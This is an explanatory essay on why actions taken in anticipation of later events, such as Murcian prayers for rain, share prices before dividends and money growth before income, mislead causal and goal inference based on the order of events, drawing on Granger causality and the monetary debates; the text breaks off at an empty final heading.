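# Why anticipatory human behavior defeats temporal-order causal inference about goals

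## What the order of events can show about a person's aims

Because causes come before their effects, an observer who sees one event regularly precede another tends to take the earlier event for the cause. This inference often fails with people, because they act in anticipation of later events. For example, families buy candles before a storm arrives. An observer who knew only the dates of the purchases and the storms might conclude that the purchases caused the storms, and even that the families wanted bad weather. The same problem arises in economics, where researchers infer causes from series of dated figures; in psychology, in the study of how people read one another's intentions; and in computer science, where programs estimate what people want from records of what they did.

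### Prayers for rain in Murcia

Murcia, a city in southeastern Spain, has an unusually long record of people acting before an event. Since at least the 14th century, its clergy have held rogations, ceremonies that ask God for rain. The town council could request them, but the clergy decided when to begin and which prayers to use, and they usually intensified the rogations until rain fell. In 1782, for instance, the council asked for prayers on 8 January because drought was harming the crops and spoiling the water. The clergy took a collection on the 12th, began three days of masses on the 28th, and led a procession through the streets on 3 February. The council recorded a notable rain on the 13th, and the clergy gave thanks on the 22nd.

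The working paper *Praying for Rain* (Espín-Sánchez, Gil-Guirado and Ryan, 2023, revised February 2026) compares the dates of prayers for rain with the dates of rain over 86,535 days, from 1600 to the end of 1836. The prayer dates come from church records. The rain dates come from the minutes of the town council, which kept its records separately, did not make them public and had nothing to gain from crediting the clergy. The minutes mention only notable rains, about one every sixteen months on average, so they miss most ordinary wet days.

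The analysis compares, for each day, whether the council noted a rain with whether the clergy had prayed for rain in the previous 30 days. It gives each calendar month its own average, so a habit of praying in rainy October could not produce the result by itself. The daily chance of a noted rain was 0.144 percentage points higher when the clergy had prayed in the previous 30 days, a 71% increase on the mean of 0.203%. Without the monthly averages the difference was 0.189 points, so the season explains some of the link but not most of it. Prayers more than two months old showed no clear relation to rain, and neither did prayers against locusts or disease. The estimate is not very precise. In a version that also accounts for older prayers, a test using randomly dated rains in place of the real ones put the probability of so large a result arising by chance at 6.8%, a little above the 5% that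 social scientists usually accept.

Prayer did not bring the rain. The explanation lies in the hazard rate of rainfall, which is the chance of rain today given that a certain number of days have passed without any. If f(t) is the probability density of a dry spell ending at day t, and F(t) the probability that it has ended by then, the hazard is

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)).

Using 92 years of modern rainfall measurements from the city, Espín-Sánchez and colleagues found that the daily chance of rain during a dry spell starts high, falls to a minimum after about two months and then rises. Late in a very long drought, it is roughly double that minimum. At 139 days, a length that only one dry spell in a hundred exceeds, it is about 4.4%. Clergy who wait for a long drought before they pray will therefore pray when rain is becoming more likely, whatever they believe or say.

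In one model of why people credited the prayers, a leader starts to pray a set number of days after the last rain and continues until rain falls. The people know how often it rains on days before prayer begins and on days of prayer. They have no other way to estimate the chance of rain in a long drought without prayer, so they assume the earlier rate would have continued. Suppose the daily chance of rain is 2% for the first sixty days of a dry spell and 4% from then on, and prayer starts on day sixty. The people see rain twice as often on days of prayer. If the chance were 3% throughout, they would see the same rate with and without prayer, and no starting day would persuade anyone who expected prayer to make a real difference.

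No later experience corrects the mistake. A run of ninety-day droughts without prayer would expose it, but such droughts never happen because the leader is already praying by day sixty. Espín-Sánchez and colleagues add that the people need not be reasoning badly, since they never see contrary evidence.

The Spanish crown came close to providing that evidence in 1837, when it abolished the tithes that helped to pay for the church. Between the decade before and the decade after, prayers for rain in Murcia fell by 2.7 a year, while notable rains in the council minutes rose by 0.7 a year, a change small enough to be chance. The comparison was meant to check that the council was not inventing rain to suit the clergy, but it also serves as a rough test of prayer itself, because the drop in prayers came from politics and not from the weather. Statisticians call this kind of change, in which someone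 sets a variable or a rule from outside, an intervention. Twenty years of data make this a weak test, but unlike the order of dates over two centuries, it bears directly on what prayer does.

A well-timed action does not prove that anyone looked ahead. In the main model of the 2026 text, clergy come to pray just before rain without forecasting it. Each new leader arrives with a randomly drawn starting day for prayers and knows nothing about the hazard of rain. A challenger whose prayers win more support replaces the sitting leader, so over the generations the surviving customs cluster around the starting day that persuades best. In an earlier version, dated May 2023, the church chooses the best moment on purpose. Both accounts lead to the same prayers followed by the same rain, and Espín-Sánchez and colleagues accept that their data cannot distinguish between them.

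### Granger causality and the information set

Economists have a standard tool for questions about order. Clive Granger, a British economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2003, proposed in 1969 to define causation through forecasting. A series X Granger-causes a series Y if past values of X improve forecasts of Y beyond what other available information, including Y's own past, gives. The definition relies on the idea of an information set, which is everything a person, or an observer, knows at a given time. Write I(t) for the observer's information set at time t, and J(t) for the same set with the history of X struck out. In the version that researchers most often test, X Granger-causes Y when

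E[Y(t+1) | I(t)] ≠ E[Y(t+1) | J(t)],

where E stands for the expected value. In words, the best forecast of the next Y changes once the forecaster may look at X.

Granger's method rests on the axiom that the past and present can affect the future, but "the future cannot influence the past" (Granger, 1980, quoted in Bodik and Pasche, 2024, *Granger Causality in Extremes*). Forecasting power alone shows only that two series are associated, and the axiom lets a researcher give the link a direction. Earlier econometricians had mostly worked with systems in which cause and effect occur at the same time. *Clive Granger* (Hendry and Teräsvirta, 2013) credits him with putting the "arrow of time" at the centre instead.

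Prayer in Murcia passes Granger's test. Espín-Sánchez and colleagues regressed each day's rain on its own lags (earlier values), then added the lags of prayer. This improved the fit at every length they tried, from one week of daily lags to thirteen weeks. Granger might have wanted stronger evidence. According to Hendry and Teräsvirta, he was disappointed that researchers mainly applied his definition to existing data, because he had meant them to compare forecasts of new observations.

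The one-week test also controls for recent rain but not for calendar effects, so part of the improvement in the forecast may be seasonal. The monthly regression does the opposite. The appendix table that should give the one-week test's coefficients has prayer, not rain, as its outcome, so readers cannot check which days of prayer contribute most to the forecast.

In the model, the start of prayer depends only on the length of the dry spell. An observer who knew exactly how long it had been dry, and how the hazard of rain changes with time, would therefore learn nothing more about when rain would come from hearing that the clergy had begun to pray. Yet the prayers still help predict rain, probably because the council's minutes omit most ordinary rains. The clergy knew how long the drought had lasted because they lived through it. A researcher working from the minutes knows this only roughly,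 and can partly recover it from the dates of the prayers. The same will happen wherever people act on better information than the observer has.

An undated lecture slide from Columbia University gives a shorter example, that Christmas card sales Granger-cause Christmas. The lecturer means that people make decisions and often think ahead, so an earlier event may be poor evidence of a cause. Taken strictly, the joke holds only for an observer without a calendar, for whom a jump in card sales is a very good sign that Christmas is near. Anyone with a calendar can already forecast Christmas perfectly, so card sales add nothing to the forecast and, by Granger's definition, do not Granger-cause Christmas.

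Whether X Granger-causes Y always depends on what else the observer knows. Hendry and Teräsvirta note that adding variables can reverse the finding in either direction. Bodik and Pasche write that Granger causality concerns prediction and does not show what an intervention would do. They allow causal language only where the researcher can assume that no hidden factor drives both series, and otherwise call X at most a "prima facie" cause. Granger defended his definition against examples of this kind.

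### How a later event can seem to cause an earlier one

Anticipation is consistent with the axiom that causes precede their effects. Shoppers buy Christmas cards in November because of a belief they already hold about December, not because the later holiday causes the purchase. Their belief is accurate because the customs and calendar that will produce the holiday also inform them.

Let tomorrow's rain be R = S + e, where S is a sign in today's sky that a walker can read and e is the part nobody can foresee. S and e are independent and have mean zero. The walker chooses a coat whose weight is proportional to the sign, A = kS. An observer who sees the coat but cannot read the sky can work out S as A/k. This reduces the variance of the observer's forecast error from var(S) + var(e) to var(e), so the coat Granger-causes the rain. But forcing the walker to leave the coat at home would not change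 the rain, which would still be S + e. The coat also stops improving the forecast once the observer learns to read the sky. Maziarz (2015), in *A review of the Granger-causality fallacy*, warns of a related problem, which is that when two series Granger-cause each other, both may have a common cause.

Economists usually assume that such beliefs are rational expectations, meaning that they equal the best forecasts people's information allows. Muth introduced the term in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), where he proposed that firms' expectations scatter, "for the same information set", around the prediction of the relevant economic theory. He meant this to describe firms' expectations, not to advise firms. It does not require them to do the theorist's calculations, forecast perfectly or agree with one another. People with rational expectations can also be badly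 wrong if they know little. As evidence, Muth pointed to surveys in which an industry's average forecast did as well as elaborate systems of equations, although firms in the same surveys underestimated how large the changes would be.

Muth's leading example is a market for a good that nobody can store, in which producers must decide on output before they know the price. Measure everything as a deviation from its normal level. Buyers take −βp at a price of p, growers plan an output of γq when they expect a price of q, and the weather adds u to the harvest. The market clears when −βp = γq + u. If growers can foresee part of the weather, and m is the part they foresee, the rational expectation of the price is

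q = −m / (β + γ).

If β and γ are both 1 and the growers correctly foresee weather that will add 10 units to the harvest, they expect a price 5 below normal and cut their planned output by 5. The harvest comes in 5 above normal, and the price falls by 5, as they expected. An observer unaware of the weather sees a cut in planting followed by a fall in price, year after year. The observer may conclude that planting less makes prices fall, and perhaps that growers who keep doing it want low prices. But had the growers planted as usual, the harvest would have been 10 above normal and the price would have fallen by 10, so their cut kept the price 5 higher than it would have been. The order of events therefore misleads the observer about both the sign of the effect and the growers' aim.

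### Three readings of the same sequence

Suppose an observer knows only that A has repeatedly come before B. A may cause B, or a forecast of B may cause A. A person may also do A in order to bring about or prevent B, and can have that purpose whether or not A has any effect.

A woman opens an umbrella a minute before the rain starts. If umbrellas caused rain and she knew it, we would naturally conclude that she wanted rain. If she opened it because of a forecast, she wanted to stay dry and may not have cared whether it rained. If she opened it as a charm to keep the rain away, she wanted a clear sky and failed to get one. The order and timing of events are the same in all three cases, so they cannot show by themselves which goal she had.

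The clergy in Murcia usually prayed to bring rain, and rarely to stop it, when storms or floods threatened. Any prayer that goes on until the weather changes will precede the change it asks for, so historians could not have told the two kinds of ceremony apart from the dates alone. They can do so because the clergy wrote down the purpose of each one.

Without such testimony, an observer has to change something and watch what happens. Taking the umbrella away would stop the rain if umbrellas produced it, but the observer would learn only about the rain. To learn about the woman, the observer could give her a false forecast of rain. If she acts on forecasts, she will take out the umbrella under a blue sky. The observer could also see what she does when there is a porch nearby. Someone who only wants to stay dry will step under it and fold the umbrella, whereas someone who is using the umbrella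 as a charm has a reason to keep it open.

### Goal, belief and options

Even an observer who is sure that a person acts on forecasts cannot infer the person's goal from the action alone. A man who walks out without an umbrella may not mind getting wet, may not expect rain, or may not own an umbrella. People's actions depend on what they want, what they believe and what they can do. Inverse planning, which means inferring a goal by working out which one would make the observed actions a good plan, therefore also requires assumptions about the person's beliefs and options.

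The rainmaking model shows how tightly these can be bound together. In an extended version, Espín-Sánchez and colleagues give rain a benefit μ and give support for the leader a cost κ. A person starts with a probability p that prayer works, and expects a daily chance of rain ω if it does. Let h₀ be the average chance of rain on days without prayer and h₁ the average on days with it. The person then supports the leader when

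(h₁ − pω − (1 − p)h₀) μ ≥ κ.

The term in ω has a minus sign because a person who expects more from prayer demands a larger rise in rain as proof. Rearranged, the condition becomes

h₁ ≥ p(ω + κ/(pμ)) + (1 − p)h₀.

For a given p, then, belief, benefit and cost affect the decision only through the sum ω + κ/(pμ). If p is 0.4, two people can reach the same sum with different beliefs and values. One expects a working prayer to bring a 5% daily chance of rain, and values rain at 250 times the cost of support. The other expects 4% and values rain at 125 times the cost. The sum is 0.06 for both, so they will always support the same leaders in the same droughts, and nobody can learn from their conduct that one of them values rain twice as much relative to the cost. Economists would say that the strength of the goal is not identified, meaning that even unlimited amounts of the available data could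 not single out one answer.

To separate belief from need, it helps to find cases where one varies and the other stays the same. One study covers 1,208 ethnic groups worldwide, of which 39% have a ritual for making rain. Among groups that live where the rainfall hazard, or the chance of rain given how long it has been dry, does not rise during a long dry spell, 30% have such a ritual. Where the hazard does rise, the share is 14 percentage points higher. This difference reflects belief, because the hazard affects how convincing the ritual looks. Need matters too. Groups that practice intensive irrigated farming, which ties them to the rain that falls in one place, are 37 points more likely to have a ritual than groups that live by herding, fishing or hunting. Average rainfall makes no detectable difference after accounting for the hazard. In the study's preferred estimate, a rising hazard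 matters only for dry spells that begin in the growing season, when people most want rain, although one alternative way of assigning dry spells to seasons gives a less clear result.

These are correlations across societies, but they bear on an old dispute about why people perform rain rites. The anthropologist James Frazer argued in 1890 that people perform them to get rain. Émile Durkheim, Ludwig Wittgenstein and others saw them as social or emotional performance. If the rites were only performance, it would be hard to explain why they are more common where the local weather makes them look effective.

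The aims of the Murcian clergy are harder to recover than those of the people who came to them. Espín-Sánchez and Gil-Guirado (2022), in *Praying for rain, resilience, and social stability in Murcia (southeast Spain)*, studied the same ceremonies and concluded that the civil and church authorities used them to control the population and preserve the existing order. In January 1651 priests also asked the council for two golden crowns before they would return the sacred images, and suggested that they could not perform the prayers without the gift. A priest who wanted followers would have good reason to let a drought run for weeks before he began, since prayers that start late convince more people. A priest who believed in prayer and wanted only rain would seem to have little reason to wait, but he might still have saved processions for the worst droughts because they took effort and sometimes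 money.

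## Share prices that move before dividends

In the coat example, the coat predicted rain because the walker could read the sky and the observer could not. Investors, too, often have information that an observer lacks. A share entitles its owner to dividends, the payments a company makes to its shareholders, so investors will pay more for a share when news leads them to expect larger dividends. The price then rises before the dividend does. Someone who saw only prices and dividends might conclude that high prices make companies pay out more, and even that investors bid prices up for that purpose.

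### How expected dividends set the price

A graduate textbook, Hamilton's *Time Series Analysis* (1994), contains a compact example. A company's dividend in year t is

D(t) = d + u(t) + δu(t−1) + v(t),

where d is the normal dividend, and u and v are independent random amounts that average zero and have no memory from one year to the next. Investors see both as they occur. The amount v affects one dividend only, like the sale of a spare building. A fraction δ of u carries over into the following year, like a large order that brings in revenue twice.

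Investors pay the present value of the dividends they expect, which is the worth today of future amounts, each discounted for the time until it arrives. If they require a yearly return of r, the price just after the year's dividend is

P(t) = E[D(t+1)]/(1+r) + E[D(t+2)]/(1+r)² + …

Nobody can foresee later values of u and v, so investors expect d + δu(t) next year and d in every year after that. The constant parts of the sum come to d/r, which leaves

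P(t) = d/r + δu(t)/(1+r).

Let d be 10, r be 5% and δ be 0.5. In an ordinary year the price is 10/0.05 = 200. Then news worth u = 2.1 arrives. Half of it, 1.05, will carry over, so the expected dividend for next year rises from 10 to 11.05. An extra 1.05 a year from now is worth 1 today, and the price rises to 201. If no more news follows and v stays at zero, the figures are these:

| Year | News u | Dividend | Price |
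|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 12.1 | 201 |
| 2 | 0 | 11.05 | 200 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 200 |

Now apply Granger's test in both directions. Next year's price depends only on next year's u, which has no connection with anything earlier. The best forecast of it is always 200, and past dividends cannot improve on that, so dividends do not Granger-cause the price. In the other direction, an observer can work out δu(t) from the price, and the best forecast of the next dividend becomes

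E[D(t+1)] = (1+r)P(t) − d/r.

At a price of 201 this gives 1.05 × 201 − 200 = 11.05, the same forecast that investors make. Past dividends alone give a worse forecast, because v adds noise to them. If u and v each have a variance of 1, the best forecast from past dividends has an error variance of about 2.13, against 2 for a forecast that uses the price. The difference is small, but it can be detected in a long enough record. The price therefore Granger-causes dividends, but not the reverse, even though only expected dividends move the price in this model.

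The coefficient of 1.05 on the price is 1 + r, where r is the return investors require. It would be a second mistake to read it as a causal effect, as if raising the price by 1 added 1.05 to the next dividend. If someone drove the price to 210 by buying shares for reasons unrelated to dividends, the dividend would not change, because the price does not appear in the equation for D. In this model r is a structural parameter, meaning that it stays fixed when policy or circumstances change. An observer who knows that investors look ahead, and that the effects of news last one extra year, can therefore use the same regression that misled the first observer to learn something about what investors want.

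### When past dividends are enough

Suppose v is always zero and δ lies between −1 and 1. An observer with a long record of dividends can then calculate the news without looking at the price:

u(t) = [D(t) − d] − δ[D(t−1) − d] + δ²[D(t−2) − d] − …

In year 2 of the table, for example, the dividend is 1.05 above normal. Half of the previous year's excess of 2.1 is also 1.05, so the observer correctly concludes that no news arrived in year 2. The formula's weights shrink for earlier years, so missing early records matter little. The price now adds nothing to the forecast and no longer Granger-causes dividends, even though investors look ahead as they did before. If δ were 2, the weights would grow for earlier years, and the best forecast from past dividends would have four times the error variance of the investors' forecast. The price would then improve the forecast even without v.

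The test thus detects a difference in information, not whether people have foresight. In *Interpreting Cointegrated Models*, Campbell and Shiller (1988) proved a similar result for dividends that don't tend to return to a fixed level. If the price is exactly a present value, then the gap between the price and the level that today's dividend would justify must Granger-cause changes in dividends, unless investors know nothing useful beyond past dividends. Campbell and Shiller regard it as normal for investors to know more, so on their view economists should expect to find prices "causing" dividends in any market where investors research future dividends.

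### Granger's defence

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, had an answer to examples of this kind. His general definition of causality assumes an observer with "all the information in the universe", an assumption he called the one completely unreal part of the definition. For practical work he used a chosen set of series instead, and warned that leaving out a relevant one could produce spurious causality.

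Granger also built a puzzle to show how this happens. A hidden series A drives X one period later, and Y and Z are two noisy readings of A. A researcher with only X and Y will find that Y causes X, and one with only X and Z will find that Z does. Granger replies that A is the cause, not Y or Z, and that the paradox disappears once A is in the data. He adds that neither Y nor Z would seem to cause X if the data held X, Y and Z. This appears to be a mistake, since two noisy readings forecast better than one, but his argument does not need it. He thought that such examples "can be resolved by widening the set of data".

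The dividend example fits this reply well. If the observer knows u, the best forecast of the next dividend is d + δu(t) whether or not the observer also knows the price, so the price correctly no longer counts as a cause. Granger later added, in a 1988 passage that Maziarz quotes, that researchers should consider only variables for which they have "some prior belief that causation is, in some sense, likely". On this defence, the economist is at fault for testing two series in isolation and leaving out the news.

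In the model, however, the price is an exact function of u, so an observer who has both can drop either one without forecasting dividends any worse. Neither therefore Granger-causes dividends when both are in the information set. Granger's 1980 axioms, as Maziarz lists them, require the researcher to exclude any series that is an exact function of others. Here each is an exact function of the other, and only someone who already knows that news moves the price will know which one to drop. The defence works for real prices because they contain noise. A noisy price is an imperfect copy of u, so when both are present, u keeps its forecasting power and the price loses it.

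All of this is of limited use to an observer who cannot see u. Such an observer cannot make the comparison the definition requires, and the comparison they can make gives the wrong answer. A thousand more years of prices and dividends would only confirm that prices help forecast dividends. More frequent data would not help either, although Granger suggested that causes and effects that seem simultaneous would often separate if economists recorded them more often. Daily records would show the price jumping on the day of the news, well before the dividend, which would make the wrong causal direction look even more convincing.

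The defence suggests looking for substitutes for u, such as figures on the company's orders or a survey of the dividends investors expect. If the price adds less to the forecast as these substitutes improve, it probably only reflected the news. If it keeps adding as much, the observer cannot tell whether the price matters in itself or the substitutes are poor. An intervention would be more decisive. Campbell and Shiller point out that when one variable causes another, changing how the first behaves will change the second, but when the first merely forecasts the second, changing how the second behaves will change the first. In the example, the share price would settle at 200 if the company promised to pay exactly 10 every year, but fixing the price at 200 would leave dividends varying as before.

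Maziarz is more pessimistic than Granger. He lists several possible explanations for a result in which one series Granger-causes another and not the reverse. The first series may cause the second, or rational expectations may make the direction appear reversed. A third series may drive both, the records may be too infrequent, or the statistical model may have the wrong form. He concludes that a researcher with no prior knowledge of the mechanism learns nothing useful from any result of the test. This seems too strong for the dividend example, where such a researcher would learn that the price can improve a forecast made from past dividends. But Maziarz is right that the researcher would not learn the direction of influence.

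Statisticians are still trying to repair the method. Adedayo (2025), in *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles*, accepts a link between two series only if it passes two tests. The series must be associated across time, and they must remain associated after the researcher accounts for the histories of all the other series. The second test removes links that come from a common cause or pass through an intermediate variable. The first guards against an error that the second can introduce, because two unrelated causes can look related once a researcher controls for their shared effect.

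This is an improvement when all the relevant series are available, an assumption Adedayo states openly. It does not help when the news is hidden. In the dividend example, this year's price is associated with next year's dividend, even after the observer accounts for past dividends, as long as v varies. The link from price to dividend therefore passes both tests, and it would fail the second only if the observer also accounted for u.

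### What real prices anticipate

Hamilton's example holds the required return fixed at 5%. If that return can change, the price could also rise from 200 to 201 without any news about dividends. Suppose investors will accept a return of 4.48% for the coming year before going back to 5%. They expect a dividend of 10 and a price of 200 a year from now, so they will pay 210/1.0448, or about 201, today. An observer who sees only the price cannot tell whether investors expect higher dividends or have become willing to accept a lower return.

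The two cases differ in the return that the owner of a share, now priced at 201, can expect over the next year. After good dividend news, the owner can expect a dividend of 11.05 and a share worth 200, a return of 5%. After the fall in the required return, the owner can expect a dividend of 10 and a share worth 200, a return of 4.48%. Guo (2002) explains in *Why Are Stock Market Returns Correlated with Future Economic Activities?* that an unexpected rise in price means that investors foresee faster dividend growth, lower discount rates (the returns they require), or both.

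In *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, Cochrane (2006) used American share prices and dividends from 1926 to 2004 to test whether the ratio of dividends to price forecasts returns or dividend growth. When the ratio was one percentage point higher, so that shares were cheaper relative to dividends, the return over the following year was on average 3.4 percentage points higher. The ratio did not detectably forecast dividend growth.

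The two forecasts are connected. Let b be the coefficient from a regression of log returns on the log of the dividend-price ratio, and c the coefficient for log dividend growth. To a close approximation,

b − c = 1 − ρφ,

where φ measures how much of the ratio's deviation from its average persists into the next year, and ρ is a constant of about 0.96. Cochrane estimated φ at 0.941, which makes the right side about 0.093. His estimate of b was 0.097 and his estimate of c was 0.008, so forecasts of returns account for essentially all of the variation in the ratio. Dividend growth even has the wrong sign, since a high ratio should go with slower growth.

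The evidence from returns is weak by itself. When Cochrane simulated data in which returns were unpredictable, b was at least as large as in the real data about 20% of the time. But if returns are unpredictable and the ratio does not grow without limit, the ratio has to forecast dividend growth. Only 1% to 2% of the simulations showed as little sign of this as the real data.

The order of events misleads here too. *Module 10 Lecture Notes*, a set of teaching notes on Cochrane's website, compares the regression of later returns on today's ratio with a regression of tomorrow's temperature on today's forecast. The forecast comes first but does not cause the temperature. Similarly, when investors start to require a higher return, they push the price down, and the higher returns follow. A price rise that an observer had attributed to optimism about dividends may instead come from investors' greater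 willingness to bear risk.

Other studies find a larger role for dividends. In *Valuation Ratios As Stock Market Predictors*, Shirvani and Wilbratte ran Granger tests on quarterly American data from 1901 to 1999. They found that the dividend yield, another name for the dividend-price ratio, helped forecast dividend growth over the next five years but did not help forecast share price growth. They read this as evidence of an efficient market, but that reading assumes a constant required return, which is the point in dispute. Their five-year periods also overlap heavily, so the 329 quarterly observations contain far fewer independent ones.

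The longer horizon does not seem to explain the disagreement with Cochrane. According to *week 1 overheads*, lecture slides from the same website, the ratio explains 22% of the variation in returns over five years and 2% of the variation in dividend growth. Lettau and Ludvigson (2005), in *Expected returns and expected dividend growth*, offer a way to reconcile some of the evidence. They found that forecasts of dividend growth changed substantially in the American market after the Second World War, but the dividend-price ratio did not reflect this. This can happen if expected dividends and required returns rise together, because higher expected dividends raise the price while higher required returns lower it.

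### Managers who seem to adjust slowly

The same confusion can lead an observer to credit company managers with an aim they may not have. In the table, the year 1 dividend is 12.1. If it stayed there forever, the share would be worth 12.1/0.05 = 242, but the price is only 201 because investors know that the effect of the order will fade. The dividend then falls by equal amounts over two years, to 11.05 and then to its normal level of 10. The managers pay no attention to the share price, but an observer could think they had noticed that the dividend was too generous for the price and were cutting it gently.

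Economists often describe such patterns with an error-correction model, which relates the changes in two series to the gap between them in the previous period. They use it for cointegrated series, which can each wander indefinitely but do not drift apart for good. The name suggests that the gap is an error and that people act to remove it, but slowly, because adjustment is costly. Campbell and Shiller showed that the same equations arise when one series forecasts the other. For instance, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates may precede a rise in short-term rates only because lenders expected the rise.

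Campbell and Shiller tested the point on work by Terry Marsh and Robert Merton, who had related changes in dividends to changes in share prices and to the earlier dividend-price ratio. Marsh and Merton took their results as evidence that managers smooth dividends, moving them only part of the way toward a target each year. Campbell and Shiller generated artificial data with no smoothing. Log dividends followed a random walk, in which each change is independent of the last, and prices were rational forecasts of dividends plus some persistent noise. The same regression on the artificial data gave results very similar to Marsh and Merton's.

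Managers may still smooth dividends, since Campbell and Shiller showed only that this regression would look much the same if they did not. An observer could check by looking at what a company pays out after a jump in earnings that its managers believe will last. If they smooth, they will raise the dividend in steps over several years instead of all at once.

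## Central banks that act before the economy moves

A central bank forecasts inflation and output in order to change them, whereas investors who buy a share because they foresee a dividend do not change the dividend. The bank's actions may therefore come before an event both because the bank foresaw it and because the actions affect it. Economists encountered this problem when they debated whether the quantity of money drives business activity.

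### The lead of money over income

Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz held that changes in the American money stock, roughly the public's cash and bank deposits, accounted for much of the business cycle. Part of their evidence was timing. In *Money and Business Cycles* (1987, first published in 1963), they compared the growth rate of money with the peaks and troughs of business from 1870 to 1960. On average, money growth peaked 18 months before business did and reached its low point 12 months before. When they treated money growth as a series of high and low steps and dated the end of each step, the leads shrank to 7 months at peaks and 4 months at troughs.

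Some of this lead may be arithmetic. The money stock kept rising through most recessions, so Friedman and Schwartz had to study its growth rate to see a cycle. But the growth rate of anything that moves in a regular wave peaks a quarter of a cycle before its level does, which is a year in a four-year cycle. If money and business rose and fell around their trends in perfect step, money growth would still lead business by a year, even without any anticipation.

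Friedman and Schwartz called timing "much less decisive about the direction of influence". They remarked that nobody would adopt a pin theory of business cycles even if the production of dressmakers' pins had the same record as money, with the same long leads. They put more weight on episodes in which money changed for reasons unrelated to current business. Between 1896 and 1913, new mines and better ways of extracting gold increased the money stock. In 1936 and 1937, the Federal Reserve doubled the reserves that banks had to hold, and money shrank. Income moved in the same direction as money each time. These episodes resemble interventions more than the average leads do, although a central bank usually considers the economy when it changes its rules.

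### Tobin's two economies

James Tobin, a Keynesian economist at Yale, attacked the timing evidence in *Money and Income* (Tobin 1969; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1970). He built two model economies, one in which money has no effect on income and one in which it drives the business cycle, and compared the leads that each would produce.

Cagan (1989), in *Money-Income Causality*, explains how money comes to lead income in an economy where it has no effect on income. Banks supply whatever money people want to hold, and people want more of it when their incomes or their financial wealth grow. As business expands, tax revenue rises and the government borrows less. Government bond issues fall faster than corporate bond issues rise, so financial wealth grows more slowly. This slowdown outweighs the extra money people want for their purchases, so the demand for money turns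 down while income is still rising, and the supply follows.

In the other economy, people's demand for money depends on permanent income, the level they expect to earn over the long run. Friedman and Schwartz estimated that a 1% rise in permanent income increases the demand for money by about 1.8%. If the money stock rises by 1%, permanent income must therefore rise by about 0.56% before people are willing to hold the extra money. If permanent income moves by a third of any change in current income, current income must jump by about 1.7% at once, so money can lead income only slightly, if at all. Cagan describes the lead in this model as short, while Hammond (1996), in *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc*, writes that money follows income. On either account, the long leads in the American data look more like the economy in which money has no effect.

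Tobin (1969) reported Friedman's answer that he knew better than to think timing had anything to do with causation. Tobin replied that readers could then treat all those pages on timing as irrelevant detail. According to Cagan, *Comment on Tobin* (Friedman, 1970) also objected that the demand for money in the first model oddly falls when business expands. Cagan adds that the model produces no lead if the government's deficit is small, as it was for most of American history. These are good reasons to doubt that Tobin had described the United States. The inference from timing still fails, because one consistent example is enough to show that money can lead income without affecting it.

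Tobin also made an argument about the central bank's decision rule, which is how it acts on what it knows. Friedman's followers complained that the Federal Reserve had let money grow when business picked up and shrink when business slackened. Tobin said that, if so, the historical link between money and income largely reflected the Federal Reserve's own responses and could not also prove that money moved income. He compared the Federal Reserve to shoe manufacturers. Shoe sales may follow national income closely, but nobody would try to steady the economy by making shoe production grow at 4% a year.

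Cagan replies that money and business activity can influence each other. A central bank that usually lets the money supply follow business activity may still be able to influence that activity when it chooses, and Cagan thinks such action could have softened the depression of 1929 to 1933.

### Christmas and the test of future values

Econlib's biography of Christopher Sims gives a simpler version of Tobin's case, in which people hold more money because they expect their incomes to rise. Tobin's model does not need this anticipation, because the lead in it comes from government borrowing and its effect on wealth.

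HET Website's *The Money-Income Causality Debate* reports that the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor supposedly announced he had discovered the cause of Christmas after noticing that the money supply surges in December and falls in January. The money supply rises before the holiday because shoppers know it is coming and draw out cash, and banks and the central bank make sure they can get it. In Kaldor's more serious argument, a central bank that wants to hold interest rates steady must supply more money as soon as demand for it increases. Output takes longer to respond because one person's extra spending has to become another person's income before it spreads. Money then moves ahead of output even if nobody foresees the full expansion.

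Sims proposed a statistical test of the direction in 1972. He recalls it in his Nobel lecture, Sims (2011), in *Statistical Modeling of Monetary Policy and Its Effects*. Friedman's followers regressed income on present and past money. Sims added future money:

Y(t) = … + b₁M(t−1) + b₀M(t) + c₁M(t+1) + c₂M(t+2) + …

where Y is income and M is money. The c's are coefficients on leads, or later values. Suppose the central bank responds to income, so that M(t+1) is half of Y(t) plus noise. Next quarter's money then contains information about this quarter's income, and c₁ will generally differ from zero. If money moves independently of income, all the c's should be zero. In American data from after the Second World War, future money did not help to explain income. Sims concluded that the data agreed with influence running only from money to income, and rejected influence running only the other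 way.

This test was stronger than counting months between peaks, but it still relied on temporal order. Sims admitted this in his 1972 paper, writing that his method rested on "a sophisticated version of the post hoc ergo propter hoc principle" (quoted in Mises Wire's *Granger Causality*).

The economist Fischer Black saw the weakness at once and told Sims that money might pass the test for the same reason share prices would. In Hamilton's dividend example, past share prices help explain this year's dividend and future prices do not, so by Sims's test, prices would appear to drive dividends. Although the test can detect money that reacts to past income, it can miss money that moves with news about future income.

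Sims's later work made Black's suspicion more plausible. By 1978 the economist Mehra had found that regressions explaining money by income and interest rates passed the same kind of test, so money and income each seemed to be a legitimate cause of the other. Sims then estimated a vector autoregression, a set of equations that forecasts each of several variables from the past of all of them. When he included interest rates and prices, past interest rates predicted much of the movement in postwar money, and past industrial production predicted a considerable part of the movement in interest rates. These results made it hard to describe changes in money as a central bank's erratic mistakes. In 1989 Sims completed the argument with a model in which the bank raises interest rates when money grows faster. In that model, money appears to cause income even though monetary policy has almost no effect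 on output.

It is still unclear how much of money's lead over output reflects anticipation. In 1980 Sims suggested that businesses foresee a fall in the return on investment, and that interest rates rise well before output falls. Cagan finds this hard to believe because it would require investors to have remarkable foresight. He accepts that expectations can move share prices early, but doubts that they explain long leads elsewhere, because policymakers rarely act on forecasts more than a quarter or two ahead. James Stock and Mark Watson found in *Interpreting Evidence on Money-Income Causality* that money still helped to predict industrial production even after they included prices and an interest rate and handled trends more carefully.

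Cagan also points out that central banks try to offset the movements they foresee as often as they reinforce them. A bank that expected a boom and tightened would make the money supply fall before income rose, the opposite of what Friedman and Schwartz found. But the timing of interest rates would still be misleading, because they would rise before income did.

### Interest rates that rise before inflation

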